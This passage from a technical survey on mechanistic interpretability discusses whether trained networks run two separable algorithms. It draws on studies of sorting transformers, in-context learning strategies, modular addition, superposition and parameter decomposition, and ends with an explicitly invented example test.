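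Perhaps we should prefer the explanation with the fewest parts. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that this sometimes picks out a single answer. They studied the Ann and Ben task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same design that differed from each other only in their random starting weights. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads that could carry the answer from one run to another. GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other five needed two, and in each of them exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough.

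The number of heads that count as carrying the answer depends on how often a swap has to succeed. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95 per cent, some of the five models needed two heads and others three. One went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. Sparsity is also a poor guide to whether a network has a second route. If one route used two heads and a backup used three, we would report only the two-head route.

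In other cases, several small sets of neurons do equally well. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires getting from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. In this example, the replacement made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

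The neurons' effects roughly added up, which could explain the separate subsets without two separate mechanisms. If the model favors "Scar" by a margin of 2 and each of the 12 neurons reduces the margin by 0.5, any five neurons will change the answer, so it's easy to find two groups of five with no member in common. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Consistent with this, Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs checking on new questions. If the pattern holds, the separate subsets tell us more about how close the model was to giving a different answer than about how many processes it was running.

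We could also require a stricter kind of causal abstraction. The XOR mappings already passed every possible swap, so more tests of that kind wouldn't exclude any of them. We would have to specify the algorithm in more detail, such as the layer in which each step happens or what every neuron does. That would eventually leave one explanation, but Sun and Toneva point out that only one set of weights implements an algorithm as detailed as the network. Two networks that differed in a single irrelevant weight would then count as running different algorithms, and we could no longer say that two machines do the same computation.

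## Testing whether a trained network runs two separable algorithms

Sorting is a good task for this question because small transformers can learn to do it in two ways. Most of the evidence in the paper by Gatmiry and his co-workers concerns differences between networks, although its title suggests that one network runs two algorithms.

### One layer or two

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers from smallest to largest. Every network had two attention layers, although one is enough for this task. After training, all of them sorted lists of 16 perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted nearly every list and others got nearly every list wrong, depending only on their random starting weights.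 Removing the first attention layer made every network fail.

Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that don't need the second attention layer single-stage, and the others two-stage. In one set of 100 networks, 26 were two-stage. With slightly larger starting weights in the second layer, all of them were two-stage, and with slightly larger starting weights in the first layer, none were.

Two-stage networks also sorted lists much longer than those in training almost perfectly, while single-stage networks failed. The likely reason is that longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between each number and the next one up, and such gaps are rare in short lists. When the researchers trained networks on lists of 32 and tested them on 32 consecutive numbers, where every gap is 1, two-stage networks made no mistakes and single-stage networks got 89 per cent of the steps right. However,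 single-stage networks with two attention heads per layer sorted long lists well, so failure on long lists isn't a reliable sign of a single-stage algorithm.

These results are good evidence that there are two ways to sort, but each network learned only one of them. The evidence for two routes within one network comes from the two-stage networks. At a gap of 1, most of these still output the right number without the second attention layer, but at larger gaps they needed it. So there seem to be two routes to the output, one directly from the first attention layer and one through the second.

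To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues took 23 two-stage networks and forced the attention on one route towards a wrong number, leaving the other route alone. They checked whether the network output that number. At a gap of 1, both redirections worked on the same input about 20 per cent of the time, though this share varied widely between networks. At a gap of 20, redirecting the direct route almost never worked, and redirecting the second attention layer almost always did.

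Gatmiry and colleagues compare the small-gap result to voting. The result shows that both routes can control the same answer, but the 20 per cent is the share of inputs on which each redirection worked by itself. To show that the routes are independent, we would have to redirect both at once, towards different numbers, and check that each still carried its own number.

Other results in the paper suggest that the two algorithms aren't independent. In most of the two-stage networks, where the second attention layer attends depends on information that has already passed through the first. When the researchers forced the first layer towards a certain number, the second usually selected a number between the current one and the forced one, as if the first had set an upper limit for the search. The second layer can't work without the first, although the direct route can work without the second layer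 at small gaps. The two digits of the binary counter have the same one-way dependence.

### Changing algorithms during training

A single network can also move from one algorithm to another as it learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this with sequences of ten possible states. Before training, they drew up a fixed number of tables, each giving the probability of every next state from every current one. Each training sequence came from one of these tables, and the network had to predict what came next. There are four natural strategies:

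| | Using how often single states occur | Using how often pairs of neighbouring states occur |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the sequence | Predict states that have been common so far | Predict states that have often followed the current one |
| Recall a table from training | Identify the table from the common states | Identify the table from the common pairs |

The network's predictions were nearly always close to those of one of the four algorithms. It began by counting single states. When there were few tables, it then learned to recall them. When there were more than about 94, it abruptly learned to count pairs of states instead. If there were fewer than an estimated 7,000 tables, it would later switch from counting pairs to recalling the tables, given enough training.

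Gibson and colleagues found a sparse circuit for each strategy. They described the network as 23 connections between its parts, replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average, and kept the connections that mattered most. Then they disabled all the others and tried adding or removing single connections. In their main examples, removing any connection from the final circuit made it worse, and adding one helped little. The circuit for recalling tables from pairs worked poorly with 64 or 128 tables, where it needed many more connections.

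In that circuit, the second attention layer averages over the sequence to produce a vector that identifies the table. The researchers took this vector from a run on a sequence generated by table A and put it into a run on a sequence generated by table B. The network then used table A to predict what would follow the current state in the second sequence. We can therefore set the table and the current state separately, but they are two variables of one algorithm, so this isn't evidence of two algorithms.

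Gibson and colleagues do propose that circuits for recalling tables and for counting pairs develop side by side, and that the prediction is a weighted mixture:

prediction = w × (prediction from pairs) + (1 − w) × (prediction from a recalled table).

The circuit that predicts better gains weight, which weakens the training signal for the other. In support of this, slowing the learning of pairs roughly doubled the threshold of 94 tables, and giving the network the identity of each table raised the threshold about tenfold.

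This is convincing evidence of competition during training, but weaker evidence that a trained network runs both algorithms, because a prediction halfway between two others could also come from one intermediate procedure. The two circuits also need different attention patterns in the first layer, which has to spread its attention over the whole sequence to recall a table from single states but concentrate it on the previous state to count pairs. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so strengthening one pattern weakens the other. Even if both circuits are at work during the changeover, we can't expect to adjust one without disturbing the other.

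### Twenty-six clocks

A network can also run many copies of the same algorithm at once. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder on division by 53, so that 30 and 40 give 17. One way to do this is to turn a hand around a clock face with 53 marks, moving it one mark for every unit. A second hand could move two marks per unit, a third three, and so on. Apart from mirror images, there are 26 such hands, which Schiffman calls modes, and in principle any one of them is enough.

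Schiffman looked for an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in the activations that is both sufficient and necessary for the task. The core is sufficient if the network stays accurate when we remove everything else, and necessary if removing the core reduces accuracy to near chance. When the networks learned to add, the core had about 15 dimensions. After much longer training it had about 50, and the number of modes was approaching 26. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed before the network failed grew considerably. The gap between these two numbers is a useful measure of redundancy.

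The cause appears to be weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of a network's weights. If one mode of strength 1 performs the task, the penalty is 1. Two equally good modes of strength ½ perform it with a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½, and spreading the work over more modes lowers the penalty further. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the networks had learned the task, the cores stayed small.

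In an ordinary run, the position of any hand determines the positions of all the others, so most combinations never occur. But if each mode has its own two dimensions, we can put one hand at 7 and another at 12. If each then carries on without affecting the other, the modes are independent in the sense we took from algebra, and we can count them as separate computations, like two computers running the same program on the same input. The network would then be running many computations but only one algorithm. We need to know the number of computations to estimate how much damage the network can survive, but we can predict its answers to new sums from the algorithm alone.

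The modes, though, are partly copies and partly components of a single, more reliable computation. Suppose the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and each hand. With only one hand, some wrong answer is always a single mark away, and it scores cos(360°/53) ≈ 0.993 against 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could reverse their order. The closest wrong answers differ from hand to hand, so if the scores from all 26 hands are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 26 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. To show that the network holds two complete copies, we would need to find two groups of modes that share no members and are each accurate enough without the other.

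### Sharing neurons

Separate procedures can share neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity and letting the patterns overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and calculating with such features is called computation in superposition.

A 2025 forum post, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, describes how to fit many small circuits into one larger network. The method copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network. It arranges the copies so that a neuron from one circuit and a neuron from another never share more than one large-network neuron. We read a small neuron's value by averaging its copies. If there are ten copies and another circuit adds 1 to the shared one, the average is off by only 0.1. *Rotations in Superposition* reports a working example and uses the same limit on sharing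 because the error calculations depend on it.

The scheme works only if few circuits are active at once. Active circuits leak a little signal into the inactive ones, and in the next layer this leaks back as noise. The largest errors therefore don't appear until the second layer, so an experiment on a network with one layer of computation would miss them. The inactive circuits also must not respond to small disturbances, or the noise would soon become larger than the signal.

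If the large network has D neurons per layer, each small circuit has d, and at most z circuits are active together, the number of circuits that fit is roughly

D² / (z² d²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 2, this gives 2,500 circuits, compared with 100 if each had its own neurons. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows much faster, exponentially with D. *Compressed Computation* (2025) credits Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) with proving such a gap between storing and computing.

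How much one layer can hold also depends on which errors we tolerate. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, consider m yes-or-no features, of which k are active, stored along random directions in a vector of d numbers. A separate unit then computes the AND of each pair of features by adding its readings of the two and checking whether the total is above a threshold, such as 1.5. If k is very small compared with m, the vector needs about this many numbers:

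| | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The average number of errors approaches zero | 16 k log m | 4 k log m |
| The chance of any error approaches zero | 8 k log m | 2 k log m |

The two rows differ because many ANDs use the same readings, which makes their errors cluster. If noise makes one inactive feature look half active, its AND with every active feature may be wrong at once. A very rare input with thousands of errors can keep the average high even when almost every input has none.

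Two procedures in superposition can therefore be only approximately independent. We can set the variables of two circuits in every combination if the network can handle two active circuits, but trying this with fifty would overload it. The two procedures' failures will also be correlated, like those of the two cycles in the wheel that sometimes sticks.

It isn't clear how often trained networks work this way. *Compressed Computation* describes dense circuits in a small network trained to compute ANDs, unlike the sparse ones in theoretical constructions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes whether a standard toy model is an example.

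### Splitting the weights

If two procedures share neurons, we can't separate them by sorting the neurons into two groups. Parameter decomposition instead splits each of the network's weight matrices into a sum of very simple matrices, each of which reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. Each component should be as simple as possible, as few as possible should be active on any one input, and removing any combination of the inactive ones should not change the output.

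These requirements leave researchers less freedom than a flexible alignment map does, because the network's own weights limit what the components can be.

Decomposing a whole language model takes a lot of computing power, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*) decompose only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large remainder. In one experiment, the inputs were two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd".

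To check the method's consistency, they ran it from two different random seeds. The two runs found very similar components, though the directions that determine where attention layers attend matched less closely. They also decomposed the model for each line separately and for both together. Of the 77 components in the joint decomposition, 69 had a close match in the separate ones: 18 in numpy's only, 19 in pandas's only, and 32 in both.

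In a larger model, Vigouroux and Sharkey plotted how much removing each component affected each of the two lines. Removing the components that mattered for only one line erased the completions and left the model's other predictions almost unchanged. They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, and the model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". This is stronger evidence than an accurate reconstruction would be, because the method doesn't train components to allow such swaps. However, they tried it on only those two pairs.

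The two completions are memorised facts, not rival algorithms for one task, and they share many components. But we would want the same kind of plot for two algorithms, with one group of components for each and perhaps a third that both use. One reason for caution is that a narrow choice of inputs can merge components that always act together. The 77 components covered what took 1,708 components in a decomposition of the whole model.

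### A combined test

None of these methods is enough by itself, but we can order them so that each step rules out something the earlier ones allow. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a network has learned to detect whether a number below 10,000 is divisible by 9. It might add up the digits and check whether the sum is 9, 18, 27 or 36, or it might have memorised a list of multiples. We suspect that it does both and outputs "yes" if either method gives that answer.

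Before we see any results, we decide which maps to allow, such as rotations of one layer with two dimensions per variable. We also write down the combined algorithm beforehand, including what happens when the routes disagree. To check for parasite features, we also pick an absurd algorithm, in which the answer depends on whether the first digit is odd.

Then we run the same search on an untrained network of the same design. Say the combined algorithm correctly predicts 95 per cent of swaps in the trained network and 52 per cent in the untrained one, and the absurd algorithm predicts 53 per cent in the trained network. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the map alone probably doesn't explain the 95 per cent.

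Next we set the variables of both routes in every combination. The two verdicts always agree on ordinary inputs, so we take the digit-sum verdict from one run and the list verdict from another. Testing the algorithms one at a time would mislead us. If we start with a multiple of 9 and change only the digit-sum verdict to "no", the network still outputs "yes" because the list verdict is still "yes". When half of all base and source numbers are multiples of 9, this happens in a quarter of swaps, so each algorithm alone would have an IIA of only 75 per cent, even in a network that ran both perfectly.

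The fourth step is to look for side effects. We replace an early value on one route, such as the digit sum, with a value that should reverse that route's verdict, and record how often each verdict changes:

| Value we replace | Digit-sum verdict changes | List verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sum | 96% | 2% |
| Closest match on the list | 3% | 94% |

Each route affects its own verdict and rarely affects the other's. If one route also strongly affected the other's verdict, one route would depend on the other, as seems to be the case in the two-stage sorting networks. If both routes strongly affected both verdicts, we might have found two descriptions of one process, as with the XOR formulas that differ only by swapping 0 and 1.

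We then remove each route, and afterwards both, and finally repeat the removals on five-digit numbers, which the network has never seen. In both sets of test numbers, half are multiples of 9:

| What we remove | Accuracy below 10,000 | Accuracy on five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 97% |
| Digit-sum route | 98% | 50% |
| List route | 98% | 97% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

On numbers seen in training, either route alone is enough. That result would also fit two copies of the same algorithm. New numbers distinguish the two routes, because adding digits still works on them but a memorised list can't include them. A network that gave all these results would be a very good candidate for running two algorithms.

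Gatmiry and colleagues have done the last two steps for sorting, using removals and longer lists. A natural next experiment would be to redirect both routes at once towards different numbers.

### Backup components

Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a network with two attention layers to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training they randomly switched off one layer or the other, but never both, so each layer learned to copy the number without the other's help.

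The decomposition missed many of the components involved because it searches for the smallest set that reproduces the output, and one layer's components are enough for that.

One suggested check is to remove a component from the full network, then from a reduced network containing only the components in the explanation. If the removal harms the reduced network but not the full one, something outside the explanation is probably compensating. The check works only when the compensation is almost complete and the harm to the reduced network is large enough to measure. It gave preliminary signs of hidden backups in a model's handling of CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, but not in the numpy and pandas example.

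More backups make removal tests harder. A network with three sufficient routes survives the loss of any two, and ten components give 1,023 possible groups to remove. Removing a component can also make the network fail even though it had another working route, because later layers may receive activations unlike any in training.

A backup might also do nothing until the main route fails, like the spare machines in Maudlin's example. Removing the main route can't distinguish such a backup from a second route that runs all the time, because the removal itself starts the backup. We also have to examine an undisturbed run. In the invented network, we would check whether the list verdict is already correct while the digit-sum route is intact. If the correct verdict appears only after we remove that route, the network has a second way to solve the problem, but it wasn't running two computations before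 we interfered.
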